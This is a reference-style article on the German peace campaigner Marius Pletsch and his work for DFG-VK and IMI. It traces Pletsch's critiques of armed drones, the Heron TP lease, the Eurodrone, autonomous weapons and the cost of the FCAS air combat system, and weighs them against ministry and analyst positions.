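# Marius Pletsch: Work on Military Drones and Autonomous Weapons in the German Peace Movement

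## Who Marius Pletsch is and which organisations Pletsch works with

Marius Pletsch is a German peace campaigner who writes about military drones, arms procurement and autonomous weapons (weapons that find and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike). Pletsch works for the Deutsche Friedensgesellschaft – Vereinigte KriegsdienstgegnerInnen (DFG-VK), a pacifist membership organisation. Since at least February 2016, Pletsch has also written for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), an association in Tübingen that publishes critical analyses of German and European military policy. Most of the work concerns disputes over whether the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, should have armed drones, what the planned European air combat system FCAS would cost, and whether states should ban autonomous weapons.

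In Germany, parliament has a real say in such matters, so outside critics can try to influence its decisions. The governing parties agreed in 2018 that the Bundestag would vote separately on weapons for the Heron TP, a leased Israeli drone, after a legal and ethical review. Pletsch (2020), in *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen*, set out that agreement in a talk to Forum DL21, a group on the left of the Social Democrats (SPD). The SPD was then in government and still arguing over its position. Members of a party that is still undecided can use the help of someone who understands procurement contracts and draws different conclusions from the defence ministry's.

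### The roles and their dates

In a social media profile, of which a copy from November 2025 survives, Pletsch lists five roles:

- policy officer ("Referent") at DFG-VK
- campaigner for "Friedensfähig statt erstschlagfähig" (roughly, "fit for peace, not for a first strike"), a campaign against medium-range missiles
- campaigner for Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons
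- member of IMI's advisory board
- editor at the journal *Wissenschaft & Frieden* ("Science and Peace")

Pletsch's role in the missile campaign has the best independent support. An undated leaflet from the campaign, Friedensfähig statt erstschlagfähig, lists Pletsch as the campaign's contact person, with the title "Campaigner", and as the person legally responsible for the text under German press law, at IMI's address in Tübingen. Pletsch also adapted the leaflet's two maps of missile ranges. The leaflet describes a Russian missile strike of 21 November 2024 and treats the expiry of the New START nuclear treaty in 2026 as still to come, so it dates from between those two events. The campaign's later *Podiumsdiskussion am 11. November in Berlin* (2026), an event notice from October, names Juli Hauschulz of the physicians' organisation IPPNW as spokesperson and does not mention Pletsch. Pletsch's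 job may have ended by then, or someone else may just have been speaking for the campaign.

The link with IMI is older. According to an author note in the December issue of Informationsstelle Militarisierung's magazine *Ausdruck* (2017), Pletsch had done an internship at IMI and by then contributed regularly. The note lists two other authors as advisory board members but groups Pletsch with the former interns, so Pletsch presumably joined the board later, before November 2025. The seat may be unpaid, since another member, Markus Pflüger, serves as a volunteer, according to *Markus Pflüger*, a profile on the website of RPTU, the university in Kaiserslautern and Landau. Pflüger also advises conscientious objectors and is active in the Trier branch of DFG-VK, so Pletsch is not the only person involved in both organisations.

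The profile confirms Pletsch's roles with DFG-VK, Stop Killer Robots and the journal as of November 2025, but not when they began. The internship is the best available clue to how Pletsch came to the subject, though the record shows only the sequence of Pletsch's work, not the motive for it.

### DFG-VK, IMI and *Wissenschaft & Frieden*

DFG-VK dates from 1892 and describes itself as the oldest organisation of the German peace movement. It brings together political pacifists and conscientious objectors and is the largest German member of War Resisters' International, a worldwide network of such groups. This description comes from a November 2024 policy paper on autonomous weapons by Çetin and Menninger, in *Feministische Außenpolitik in der Praxis*. Elvin Çetin was then also a policy officer at DFG-VK and had the regulation of autonomy in weapons as a main subject, so Pletsch has not been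 the only person speaking for the organisation on this subject.

The paper is a fair example of how a pacifist standpoint influences the research. Çetin and Menninger use the Red Cross's definition and concede that it excludes Lavender and Habsora, two Israeli programs that propose targets in Gaza. They still discuss the programs at length because they want international rules to cover them too. Their pacifism affects how much they want the rules to cover, but not the definition they use.

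The Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI) has existed since 1996. In its *English texts*, it describes itself as a mediator between the peace movement and academic work on conflict. It has charitable status and is funded by donations and membership fees. In 2017, members who paid at least five euros a month received the magazine free, while other readers could buy single issues for €3.50 or subscribe for €35 a year. IMI's income therefore comes largely from people who share its outlook, so it does not depend on ministries or arms companies, but it has little reason to publish arguments for rearmament.

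IMI's working method is more sober than its slogans. The editors of *Ausdruck* explained that, for a 2017 congress on information warfare, IMI had worried about drifting into speculation or conspiracy theory and so kept to well-documented plans that the German government, the EU and NATO had themselves stated. Pletsch's first traceable article, which Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2016) published, takes much the same approach. Pletsch quotes ministry papers and the defence trade press, then adds a judgement, for instance that "effectors", the military term for bombs and missiles, plays down what they do. Readers who distrust the politics can still check the quotations, but the selection is harder to check, since an association founded to criticise militarisation will look hardest for evidence of it.

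IMI combines policy analysis with antimilitarist activism, and in November 2025 it did both within a few days. Seifert (2025), in *Stellungnahme*, submitted IMI's written comments on a bill to speed up military planning and procurement, for a hearing of the Bundestag's economic committee on 10 November. Shortly afterwards, more than 150 people came to IMI's annual congress in Tübingen, whose motto translates as "Military republic? Refuse!". Rude (2025), in *IMI-Kongress*, reported that the congress offered practical advice on refusing military service and that stencils outside the hall read "soldiers are murderers". IMI's magazine, *Ausdruck*, also combines factual reporting with interpretation. In the editorial of the first issue of 2026, Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2026) reports that FCAS has run into serious trouble and interprets the purchase of "kamikaze drones" as a milestone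 on the way to automated warfare.

*Wissenschaft & Frieden* is closer to the universities. The Peace Academy's *Membership of the editorial board of Science & Peace* ranks it first among interdisciplinary German-language academic journals on peace, for both researchers and activists. The Peace Academy is an interested party, since one of its staff had just joined the editorial team. The journal has appeared since 1983. Research institutions and professional associations publish it, and it sells subscriptions and asks readers for support.

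The journal has peace in its name, but not all its contributors start from pacifism, so its editors also handle arguments that would be out of place in a DFG-VK leaflet. In *Abschreckung vs. Rüstungskontrolle?*, published in the third issue of 2026, on new technologies in war, Mutschler (2026) contrasts people who think that Russia has no interest in attacking NATO, or that existing forces can largely deter it, with people who see a threat to the Baltic states and usually want massive rearmament. Mutschler weighs the arguments of both camps and regards the choice between deterrence and arms control as partly a false one.

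### The campaign against medium-range missiles

"Friedensfähig statt erstschlagfähig" began as a response to a four-sentence statement of 10 July 2024, in which the American and German governments announced that the United States would station three kinds of land-based missile in Germany from 2026: the Tomahawk cruise missile, the SM-6 ballistic missile and the hypersonic Dark Eagle. The INF treaty of 1987 had banned such missiles until the United States gave notice in February 2019.

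In the leaflet for which Pletsch was responsible, the campaign demands an end to the deployment plan and to German participation in European hypersonic and cruise missiles. It also explicitly rejects Russian missiles of this class. It calls for new arms control talks, for example on a successor to the INF treaty with more parties, and in the long run for a new peace order in Europe. About 50 organisations belonged to the campaign at the time, and their contributions and private donations funded it.

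The campaign's main objection to the missiles is that land-based missiles can reach command posts and missile sites deep in Russia with so little warning that they suit a surprise attack. It says Russia would then have to keep its forces on constant alert, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The campaign also argues that the missiles would fuel a new arms race and make Germany a higher-priority target for Russia.

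The leaflet's figures support the first argument better for the Dark Eagle than for the Tomahawk. At its top speed of about 21,000 km/h, a Dark Eagle would cover its range of 2,775 km in roughly eight minutes, while a Tomahawk, at about 920 km/h, would need an hour and three quarters to fly 1,600 km. The Tomahawk's short warning time depends on flying undetected, which it can also do when launched from a ship, and this weakens the claim that basing on land makes the difference. The campaign acknowledges that none of the three missiles can currently carry a nuclear warhead, and that the number of missiles (up to 250) and the site (possibly Grafenwöhr in Bavaria) were estimates.

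The American deployment plan seems to have been dropped by mid-2026. Henken (2026), in *Nach den US-Mittelstreckenwaffen ist vor deutschen Mittelstreckenwaffen*, a talk printed in the communist newspaper *Unsere Zeit*, discusses the consequences of an American decision and, as the title indicates, expects German missiles to follow. Consistent with this, the campaign Friedensfähig statt erstschlagfähig, by then an alliance of 56 organisations, no longer mentions an American deployment in its October 2026 notice. It instead discusses German plans to buy medium-range weapons for up to €12 billion, and still calls for an international agreement to limit such weapons.

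### Publications and talks

Alongside the FCAS cost study, the traceable record runs as follows:

- **February 2016:** "Eine Drohne für Europa" ("A Drone for Europe"), an article in *Ausdruck* on the planned European drone. It is the earliest publication found so far.
- **6 November 2017:** a review of Emran Feroz's book on the American drone war, in the left-wing daily *junge Welt*. IMI reprinted it in *Ausdruck* that December under the title "Angst vor klarem Himmel" ("Fear of a Clear Sky").
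- **9 December 2020:** the talk on armed drones to the Baden-Württemberg regulars' table of Forum DL21.
- **Between late November 2024 and early 2026:** the leaflet against medium-range missiles, with Pletsch as the person legally responsible.
- **2025:** "Friedensorganisationen starten Abrüstungsappell" ("Peace Organisations Launch Disarmament Appeal"), in the fourth issue of that year's *Ausdruck*, according to the contents page of Informationsstelle Militarisierung's *Ausdruck* (2025).

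All of these appeared on the political left or inside the peace movement, so Pletsch was mostly addressing people already inclined to agree. The SPD group is a partial exception, because its party had votes in the Bundestag and was undecided.

### Drone, armed drone, autonomous weapon

A drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. The Bundeswehr flew one model, the Heron 1, over Afghanistan to take pictures. It belongs to the MALE ("medium altitude, long endurance") class of drones, which can fly as high as 15,000 metres and stay up for at least 24 hours. Though unarmed, the Heron 1 could contribute to airstrikes because, as Pletsch pointed out in the 2016 article, partner states could be asked to bomb what it had found.

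An armed drone carries bombs or missiles that a crew on the ground can release. The standard example is the American MQ-9 Reaper, which the United States has used to kill terrorism suspects. Pletsch put the German defence ministry's definition on a slide in 2020. It describes armed drones as unmanned aircraft that a pilot steers remotely in the area of operations, but doesn't mention weapons. Many Germans also call any armed drone a "Kampfdrohne" (combat drone), as Pletsch did in the title of that talk. Strictly, the word refers to aircraft such as the French-led nEUROn, a stealth jet meant to fight its way through defended airspace, whereas a Reaper or a Heron needs airspace that its own side already controls.

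Çetin and Menninger use the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that identifies, tracks and attacks targets by itself once a person has switched it on. Their examples include the Israeli Mini Harpy, a loitering munition that circles over an area, looks for a target and dives into it. It is marketed as having a fully autonomous mode. The Turkish Kargu-2 is better known because it reportedly attacked people in Libya in 2020 without direct human control, though how autonomous it was is disputed.

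The aircraft may look the same in all three cases, but an armed drone differs from an autonomous weapon in who chooses the target, and the boundary can move. Many loitering munitions still need a person's approval for each attack, but according to Çetin and Menninger, developers could remove that step. In another arrangement, the machine runs the whole attack and a person can only veto it.

Governments can also define autonomous weapons so narrowly that almost no weapon qualifies. In the 2020 talk, Pletsch objected that the German government's definition included criteria such as "self-awareness". No weapon then in service was self-aware, so a ban using that definition would not have applied to any of them.

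## Armed drones for the German forces, 2016 to 2020

Pletsch's two main texts on armed drones are almost five years apart. "Eine Drohne für Europa", his 2016 article for Informationsstelle Militarisierung, explains why governments wanted the Eurodrone, a medium-altitude, long-endurance drone that Germany, France, Italy and Spain planned to build together. His December 2020 talk is mainly about whether the Heron TP, which the Bundeswehr had leased as a stopgap until the Eurodrone arrived, should carry missiles.

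### Who wanted a European drone

The project began in May 2015, when the German, French and Italian defence ministers signed a declaration of intent for a definition study, which would work out what the aircraft had to do. Spain joined at the end of the year. Germany was to pay €18.6 million of the study's €60 million cost, and the other three countries €13.8 million each. French officials wanted an aircraft better than the American Reaper, and it was also supposed to guard borders, help the police and respond to disasters.

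Pletsch explains the Eurodrone project by the interests of governments, arms companies and the EU. Ursula von der Leyen, then the German defence minister, argued for it in a 2014 interview on the grounds that Europe should depend less on other states, especially after the revelations about American surveillance, and that the technology had civilian uses. She also said that Germany would find no European partners for a drone that could not carry weapons. Industrial policy was another factor. In 2013 Rainer Arnold, the SPD's defence spokesman, had warned that buying an American drone off the shelf would hinder the development of a European one.

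The German public was less keen. In a 2013 survey by the Bundeswehr's own research centre, 24% of respondents supported armed drones, 50% opposed them and 26% had no opinion or gave no answer. In 2015 the ministry told the centre to leave out the question on drones. Pletsch took this as a sign that the ministry had stopped caring what people thought once von der Leyen had made up her mind. That may be right, but the same instruction also removed questions on the Ukraine conflict and the deployment in Afghanistan, so the ministry seems to have wanted no new figures on several awkward subjects.

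Pletsch describes how arms companies put pressure on governments. They now develop products with their own money, offer them to governments and then warn that skills and jobs will disappear if nobody buys them. Airbus put €500 million into a drone called Talarion. When the project was in danger in 2011, a representative of the metalworkers' union IG Metall suggested that stopping it would end military aircraft production in Germany, which supposedly meant 25,000 jobs. The governments let the project end, and 250 to 300 of the 600 people working on drones at Airbus lost their jobs. Three years later the same union representative said a European drone would secure 1,500 jobs at one Bavarian site, and Airbus did not explain to a journalist where the figure came from.

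The EU contributed research money and new flight rules. Large drones could not simply fly in the same airspace as airliners, so the European Defence Agency led a €50 million project on technology that lets a drone avoid a collision even after its crew has lost contact with it. The European Commission also paid for drone research. Its research programmes may not fund purely military work, but the Commission allowed "dual use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Pletsch called this use of the money questionable at the least.

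The Commission's spending on drone research is hard to establish. *Eurodrones Inc.*, a critical study that Pletsch cites, puts it at about €315 million. The Commission would not confirm that total and gave a figure of €17.7 million. The gap is much less damning than it looks because the study added up several research programmes, whereas the Commission counted only the one that ran from 2007 to 2013. The two sides may also have disagreed about what counts as drone research, and Pletsch's article doesn't settle this.

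### Whether rearmament with drones is automatic

Pletsch concludes that "there is no automatism towards more armament". Von der Leyen had described drones able to carry weapons as a standard of the future, and Pletsch called this a surrender of politics to military and economic logic. Pletsch thinks politicians who want armed drones should say so rather than present them as a necessity.

The history in the article is fairly good evidence that companies and unions cannot make governments buy drones. France and the Netherlands started a drone project called EuroMALE in 2001 and gave up in 2006, after planning problems, changing requirements and doubts about the cost. Talarion ended in 2012 because the states involved would no longer pay for it. Mantis, a French-British project, then failed for lack of government interest. At least one of these projects should have survived if companies and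 unions had that power.

Fabian Hinz of the IISS, a defence think tank, has the opposite politics to Pletsch but also thinks governments had a choice. In heise online's *Heron TP drone*, he complains that Germany had research and prototypes but lacked the political will to turn them into weapons, a lack of will that Pletsch would presumably welcome. His example is an anti-radar drone that the German company Dornier designed in the late 1980s. Germany never produced it, but the design reached Israel and became the Harpy. Iran copied the Harpy to make the Shahed-136, which Russia now fires at Ukraine.

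A weakness in the argument is that the three projects failed over money, requirements and lack of interest, and nothing in the article suggests that public opposition stopped any of them. They show that governments can reject such projects, but not that a peace movement can get them to do so. The governments also tried again after each failure.

### The Eurodrone in 2026

Pletsch forecast in 2016 that the Eurodrone would not be ready for the market before 2025, which was correct but much too optimistic. In the 2020 talk, Pletsch gave the dates planned at the time as 2021 for the contract, 2025 for the first flight and 2028 for the first deliveries. The four countries have since ordered 20 systems, each with three aircraft and two ground stations, according to Airbus (2025). Germany's share is 21 aircraft. In mid-2026, Shephard Media still listed no Eurodrones as delivered. The design has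 passed its final review, and The Defense Post's *Eurodrone Passes Critical Design Review, Moves Toward Prototype Phase* describes prototypes and ground tests as the next steps.

Germany also has to pay more. In November, Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026) reported in *Eurodrone*, an article for a Greek aviation magazine, that the Bundestag's budget committee had added €798.9 million, with €291.3 million for 2027 and €507.6 million in commitments for later years. The official reasons are design improvements and a new way of sharing costs, which probably reflects a French decision to do less. An automatically generated summary printed with the article puts the prototype's first flight in 2029, a year after the Bundeswehr was supposed to receive its first aircraft.

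Accounts differ on whether France is still a partner. In February 2026 Security.Table's *Euro drone* (2026) reported that France was apparently negotiating its exit. In June a senior Airbus manager insisted that France remained a full industrial partner and future customer, Jennings (2026) reported from the Berlin air show in *ILA 2026*. Three weeks later Éric Trappier, the head of the French manufacturer Dassault, said "Airbus told us to get out," according to Airforce Technology.

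Trappier also doubts that the Eurodrone is still useful, and told the French Senate that it could be "a fairly easy target" where allied forces do not control the air (Jennings, 2026, *Dassault questions continued relevance of Eurodrone*). Dassault is in a dispute with Airbus and reportedly wants compensation, so Trappier is not a neutral source. But Pletsch had described the same weakness ten years earlier, noting that drones of this class are slow, show up on radar and cannot fly above air defences.

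### The Heron TP lease

The Bundeswehr needed an interim drone because the Eurodrone was years away. In January 2016 the German defence ministry (BMVg) chose the Heron TP over an American competitor. According to Pletsch's article, the plan at that point was to lease three to five drones for at least €580 million. Two Bundestag committees approved the lease on 13 June 2018, and according to the ministry, the procurement office signed the contract with an Airbus subsidiary the same day.

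By then the price had risen. In the talk, Pletsch put it at between €897 million and €1,437 million for the period until about 2029. For this, Germany would get five drones with an option on two more, four ground stations, two simulators and the use of Israel's Tel Nof air base. The drones were to fly up to 6,000 mission hours a year, in at most two areas of operation at a time.

The lease was formally for unarmed aircraft, but two details in Pletsch's slides show that the question of weapons was less open than the promise of a separate vote suggests. The contract already included €50 million to prepare the drones for weapons. And when the American manufacturer General Atomics challenged the choice in court, the judges in Düsseldorf recorded that the Heron TP better suited the air force's plans for arming it, because it could carry precision weapons with a small, adjustable effect. The air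 force had therefore chosen the aircraft partly for the weapons it could carry, before parliament had agreed to arm it. The Bundestag could still refuse, but the money already spent on preparing the drones for weapons would then have been wasted.

### The Social Democrats' six conditions

The SPD had been putting off a decision on armed drones for years. In 2017 it objected to buying munitions for the Heron TP, and the governing parties took the item off the agenda. In May and June 2020 the ministry held public discussions under the label "#Drohnendebatte2020". Leading Social Democrats then signalled that they might agree under strict conditions, which were set out in a letter of 2 July. After an expert hearing in the Bundestag on 5 October, the party's defence specialists indicated their approval. The resistance within the party came from the regional associations in Berlin and Baden-Württemberg,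 the organisation for older members, and Forum DL21, the group that Pletsch was addressing.

Pletsch went through the letter's six conditions and compared them with the rules that the ministry had published a day later.

| Condition in the SPD letter | Pletsch's verdict |
|---|---|
| An explicit ban on extrajudicial killings | Unclear, because the government's legal position remained vague |
| A categorical rejection of fully automated drones and other weapons | Unclear, because the government had not followed this through at the UN talks in Geneva |
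| A binding, public concept for using the drones | None given |
| Use only where the mandate for a mission explicitly provides for it | Not met, because mandates would name only a capability |
| Control stations in the country of deployment | None given |
| The best possible care and psychological support for the crews | None given |

Pletsch declared only one condition unmet, a milder result than one might expect from a pacifist speaking to opponents of armed drones. The ministry's rules seem to meet the SPD's fifth condition, since they place the pilots in the area of operations. In 2016 Pletsch was still wondering whether crews would in future work from Jagel, an air base in northern Germany, and quoted a Bundeswehr drone pilot who thought that being in Afghanistan gave crews a better sense of the mission.

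The dispute about mandates affects what the Bundestag votes on. The government needs parliament's consent to send soldiers on an armed mission abroad, and its request has to list the capabilities that the forces will use. The ministry thought this was enough, but the SPD letter required the mandate to mention drones explicitly. Under the ministry's reading, members could approve a mission with armed drones without the word "drone" appearing in the text. Parliament would not lose control, because members could still ask about drones or reject the whole mission, but an explicit mention would make it harder to overlook what they were agreeing to.

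The question of extrajudicial killings is harder to judge. The ministry's rules allow attacks in an armed conflict only on legitimate military targets. Beyond that, the crew may generally use force against people only to avert a danger to life or limb. Except in self-defence, a fairly senior officer must approve each use of a weapon after consulting a legal adviser, and the more likely civilian harm is, the higher the level at which the decision must be made. A government that follows these rules would not run an American-style programme of killings far from any battlefield. But the passages on Pletsch's slides do not contain the explicit ban that the SPD wanted, and much depends on whom a government regards as a legitimate target and where it thinks an armed conflict is taking place.

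### The ministry's case

The ministry makes some of its most direct arguments in *Offene Fragen aus dem LiveChat zur #Drohnendebatte2020 am 18. Mai 2020* (BMVg, 2020), a set of written answers to questions from the public. It argues mainly that armed drones protect soldiers. A drone can watch over a camp or a patrol for many hours, send live pictures and strike at once if someone attacks. According to the ministry, no other weapon can do all of this.

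The second argument is that the weapons would be smaller. When a questioner asked why British drones had killed so many bystanders in Afghanistan, the ministry disputed the premise but conceded that American and British warheads there had often been too powerful. The Heron TP was to have a missile whose effect the crew could adjust, down to a warning shot. The ministry added that long observation makes it easier to tell fighters from civilians.

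A questioner asked the ministry how an armed drone could have prevented the 2009 Kunduz airstrike, in which American jets called in by a German officer killed many Afghan civilians. The ministry replied that a drone allows a closer look and a quick reaction, and uses less explosive than a fighter jet. The smaller warhead is an advantage, but the closer look comes from the camera, which an unarmed drone also has.

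On political control, the ministry pointed out that the Bundestag decides both on buying the weapons and on each mission. But the executive makes the detailed rules of engagement and keeps them secret so that opponents cannot prepare for them. Another questioner asked whether future governments would be as strict as the current one. The ministry answered that every past government had acted lawfully and that there was no reason to doubt future ones. This answer is probably enough for people who already trust the state, but it does little for those who want the limits in writing because they cannot know who will govern next.

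### Dahlmann's middle position

Anja Dahlmann also worried about armed drones but did not share Pletsch's view of the Heron TP. She led a project on regulating autonomous weapons at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, a Berlin think tank that advises the government and parliament. In *Heron TP*, written three months before the talk, Dahlmann (2020) calls the protection of soldiers a very strong and valid argument for arming the five drones. She considers arming them fairly unproblematic in itself, partly because the pilots would be in the area of operations.

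She also thinks it would achieve little. Five drones cannot protect all the Bundeswehr's convoys and camps, and a well-equipped army could easily shoot down the slow Heron TP.

Dahlmann worried that the Heron TP would be the first step towards further armed drones, namely the Eurodrone and the drones of FCAS. Engineers would then move one function after another from the ground station to the aircraft, because a drone that needs less contact with its pilot reacts faster and is harder to jam. Each change would look reasonable by itself, but at some point the drone would be able to choose and attack targets in complicated situations without anyone having decided that it should. She therefore wanted the Bundestag to set a clear rule on human control, which it had not yet done in any resolution.

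Dahlmann and Pletsch agree that the drift towards autonomy is not inevitable and that parliament ought to stop it, but they disagree about where. Arming five slow drones matters little if the Bundestag can be relied on to draw Dahlmann's line later. But if it is more likely to keep postponing that decision, refusing the missiles is safer, because a refusal is easy to check. Pletsch complains that two coalition agreements against autonomous weapons had led to little in Geneva, which is some evidence for refusing.

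### What happened to the missiles

The SPD withheld its consent in December 2020, and the decision passed to the next parliament. In April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale attack on Ukraine, a new coalition under an SPD chancellor agreed to arm the drones, according to Overt Defense's *German Government Agrees On Drone Munition Procurement* (2022). A Bundestag committee approved the purchase of 140 missiles from Israel for €152.6 million, 60 for training and 80 for operations. DefenceTalk quotes the ministry's explanation that Russia's attack had made it more urgent to equip the Bundeswehr fully. This is a somewhat odd reason for arming the Heron TP, because the 2020 debate had been about protecting patrols in places like Afghanistan and Mali, and Dahlmann had judged the drone less useful in a war between regular armies.

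The supplier was expected to deliver the missiles within two years, but the Heron TP project as a whole was running late. When Pletsch gave the talk, the first systems were due to be operational in March 2021. According to Jennings's *Heron TP makes maiden German flight*, the aircraft did not fly in German airspace until May 2024. Wall's *Luftwaffe Sees Delay In Introducing Armed Heron TP* reports that the air force later blamed the military situation in Israel for a further delay in arming it. This explanation is plausible because the ministry had planned to do all the weapons training there.

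The drones were probably still unarmed in mid-2026. In another Berlin air show report headed *ILA 2026*, Jennings (2026) describes the German Heron TP as an aircraft for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and there is no public sign that the Bundeswehr has fitted the missiles. The stopgap is also becoming more permanent. The budget committee approved the purchase of Heron TPs in September 2025, according to Defense Mirror's *Germany Approves Procurement of Patriot Missiles, Israeli Heron TP Drones* (2025). Militarnyi's *Germany Plans to Buy Israeli Heron TP Drones* reports a plan to buy three more aircraft, for a fleet of eight.

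Events have not followed the sequence Dahlmann expected. The Heron TP apparently has no missiles yet, the Eurodrone has not flown, and Germany and France gave up their joint FCAS fighter in June 2026, as Rinke (2026) reported in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*. The Bundeswehr is instead acquiring one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit their target. Two German types passed live-fire tests in November 2026, and Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, reported that the procurement office wanted the first deliveries and troop training to start before the end of the year. The long argument over the Heron TP was about a different kind of aircraft, which a crew steers throughout its flight and brings home.

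## What the European air combat system FCAS would cost

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS), in which Dahlmann expected drones to become more autonomous, was a far larger commitment than the Heron TP lease. France and Germany agreed on it in 2017, Spain joined in 2019, and the three countries wanted it to replace their current fighter jets from 2040. In *Flug ins Ungewisse* ("Flight into the Unknown"), a study Greenpeace published in December 2023, Pletsch estimated that FCAS would cost between €1.1 trillion and €2 trillion. That is eleven to twenty times the development cost that press reports usually gave.

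### The jet, the drones and the data network

Vogel (2021), in *Future Combat Air System*, describes FCAS as concentric circles with a new crewed fighter jet at the centre. The jet is surrounded by "remote carriers", drones that range from missile-sized to large enough to accompany it as a wingman. A protected data network, the "combat cloud", connects them. The outer circle contains everything else that would exchange data with them, such as older fighters, tanker aircraft, ships, satellites and the Eurodrone. Many people use "FCAS" to mean only the jet, so two cost estimates for "FCAS" may not cover the same equipment.

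The partners divided the work into seven fields. Dassault led on the jet, Airbus in Germany on the drones and the combat cloud, and the Spanish company Indra on the sensors. The other fields were the engine, stealth technology and simulation.

The companies wanted to use artificial intelligence at every level. *Luftkampfsystem FCAS* (Marischka 2023), which IMI published in the same month as Pletsch's study, collects what was publicly known about these plans. Much was secret or undecided, and the best-documented use is target recognition. Airbus and the Fraunhofer institute FKIE, which has close ties to the Bundeswehr, ran a working group on the responsible use of such technology. In the group's simulation, software identified mobile Russian air defence systems and gave each a confidence score, such as 83% or 87%. A person could then attack the target, ignore it or ask for another assessment.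 Members of the group mentioned 70% or 80% as examples of scores that might permit an attack. Even if the scores were accurate, about three in ten targets with a score of 70% would be misidentified.

Software would also have advised the crew. Wolfgang Koch, FKIE's chief scientist, describes a "cognitive assistance" that sifts sensor data, judges how plausible the result is and offers options for using weapons. He warns that people may accept these options uncritically. Members of the working group thought a pilot would realistically have three to five seconds to decide.

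Marischka doubts that anyone can exercise real control in so little time. I think the stronger objection is that a pilot shown the system's conclusion could not check its basis, even with more time. A program on board a drone may classify a vehicle, and a second program elsewhere in the network may then assess the situation without the original sensor data. Marischka accepts that the working group seriously wanted to build human control into the design, but doubts that France and Spain would agree to a system slower than its rivals.

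The drones would have steered themselves, changed course and reordered their lists of targets. In electronic warfare, AI would have hidden the system's own radio signals and helped to find or imitate the enemy's. AI for electronic warfare was the closest to use. In June 2023, the Swedish company Saab and the Munich start-up Helsing received a contract to equip 15 German Eurofighters with such AI by 2028.

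### What Pletsch counted

Jürgen Wagner quotes the central passage of Pletsch's study in the March 2026 issue of IMI's magazine. Pletsch added up the system's life-cycle costs, which cover development, purchase and maintenance for as long as it is in use, until at least the 2070s. Maintenance is especially expensive. Greenpeace's peace expert, Christoph von Lieven, warned that future generations would have to pay off the debt through cuts to social welfare and climate protection.

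The figures in circulation differ so much mainly because they count different things:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| €4.468 billion | The German share that the Bundestag approved in June 2021 to get development going |
| About €100 billion | Development up to the first deliveries, planned for 2040 |
| €500 billion | The turnover that industry insiders expected |
| €1.1 trillion to €2 trillion | Development, purchase and upkeep until at least the 2070s, as Pletsch estimated |

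If development cost €100 billion, it would make up only 5 to 9% of Pletsch's total. Most of the rest would go on buying the aircraft and keeping them in service for decades. Archambault (2026) also says that most of the investment goes to maintenance, service and upgrades, in *The Restructuring of FCAS*, a policy brief for the German Council on Foreign Relations. This supports Pletsch's decision to look beyond development, but not the specific total.

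The €500 billion figure is harder to compare with Pletsch's. Marischka presents it as the total volume of the programme, but Henken (2021), in *Zur Aktualität und Brüchigkeit von FCAS*, describes it as turnover, which is what companies earn. Turnover would normally include exports, which foreign taxpayers pay for, and would leave out what the armed forces spend on their own maintenance staff, so it is a poor measure of what the three governments would have to pay.

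If the partners had shared Pletsch's total equally and spread it evenly over fifty years, each would have paid about €7 billion to €13 billion a year. That is still a lot of money, but a parliament can compare it with an annual defence budget more easily than a total in the trillions. Actual payments would have been uneven, peaking when the air forces bought their aircraft.

### Why the estimate could be wrong

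Nobody can forecast precisely what FCAS would cost, so Pletsch gives a wide range. Its high end is €900 billion above its low end, a difference nine times the usual estimate for development.

The total depends above all on how many aircraft the countries buy and how long they fly them. In 2023 the partners had not settled what the jet should be like. Two years later Dassault's head, Éric Trappier, told a French parliamentary commission that there was still no agreement on the jet's size. If governments had bought fewer jets, or replaced some with cheap drones, the cost could have been well below Pletsch's range.

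Inflation can also make a long-term cost forecast look larger than it is. If prices rise by 2% a year, they are about 2.7 times as high after fifty years. Comparing a sum in 2070s prices with a 2023 budget would therefore greatly exaggerate the burden. Stating the sum in constant prices would avoid this.

However, European arms projects have a poor record on cost. According to the Bundeswehr's armaments report of April 2024, which Wagner cites, the Eurofighter with its new radar was 63 months late and about €9 billion over its planned cost. FCAS was technically more ambitious than the Eurofighter, and Vogel pointed out in 2021 that none of the companies involved had yet manufactured stealth technology. Disputes over intellectual property could also have made maintenance more expensive, since a manufacturer that does not share its technical documents faces no competition for repairs.

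Trappier warned in 2022 that the first deliveries might come in 2050 rather than 2040. With that delay, the air forces would have paid longer for development and for keeping old jets in service, but for ten fewer years of FCAS upkeep by the 2070s. Their total costs up to then might have fallen, even as each year of use became more expensive.

The German government neither confirmed nor disputed Pletsch's range. In July 2024, answering questions from the opposition CDU/CSU rather than responding to Greenpeace, it said that a valid estimate of the total cost was not yet possible (Deutscher Bundestag, *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Projekt Future Combat Air System*, 2024). It classified its spending plans up to 2027, so members of parliament could read them but the public could not. Neither industry nor independent analysts appear to have published a competing life-cycle estimate.

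The government's answer is a reason to doubt any exact figure, including Pletsch's. It is also awkward for the government, because three years earlier the Bundestag had approved €4.468 billion for a programme whose full price the defence ministry still could not estimate. Pletsch's range may be far off, but it gave members of parliament a rough idea of the costs that might follow that first payment.

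### Why the joint jet failed

German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and French President Emmanuel Macron gave up on the joint fighter in June 2026 after months of deadlock. Analysts agree on most of the facts but disagree about who was to blame.

Joachim Weber, a security researcher at the University of Bonn, mainly blames Dassault. In an interview for the university's security studies centre, CASSIS (2026), he argues that the company wanted a stronger French leadership role than the partners had agreed. The metalworkers' union IG Metall also holds Dassault responsible for the delays, and in *FCAS* it called for two separate aircraft within the programme. According to press reports in 2025, Dassault demanded 80% of the work on the jet, which the company denies. Trappier complained that he had to agree everything with Airbus in Germany and Airbus in Spain, although Dassault was formally in charge.

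Archambault puts more of the blame on the governments. France wanted a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Germany needed neither, and wanted a stealthier successor to the Eurofighter that was strong in combat against other aircraft. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026) describes the same conflict, but also concludes that governments have few ways to make an unwilling company cooperate.

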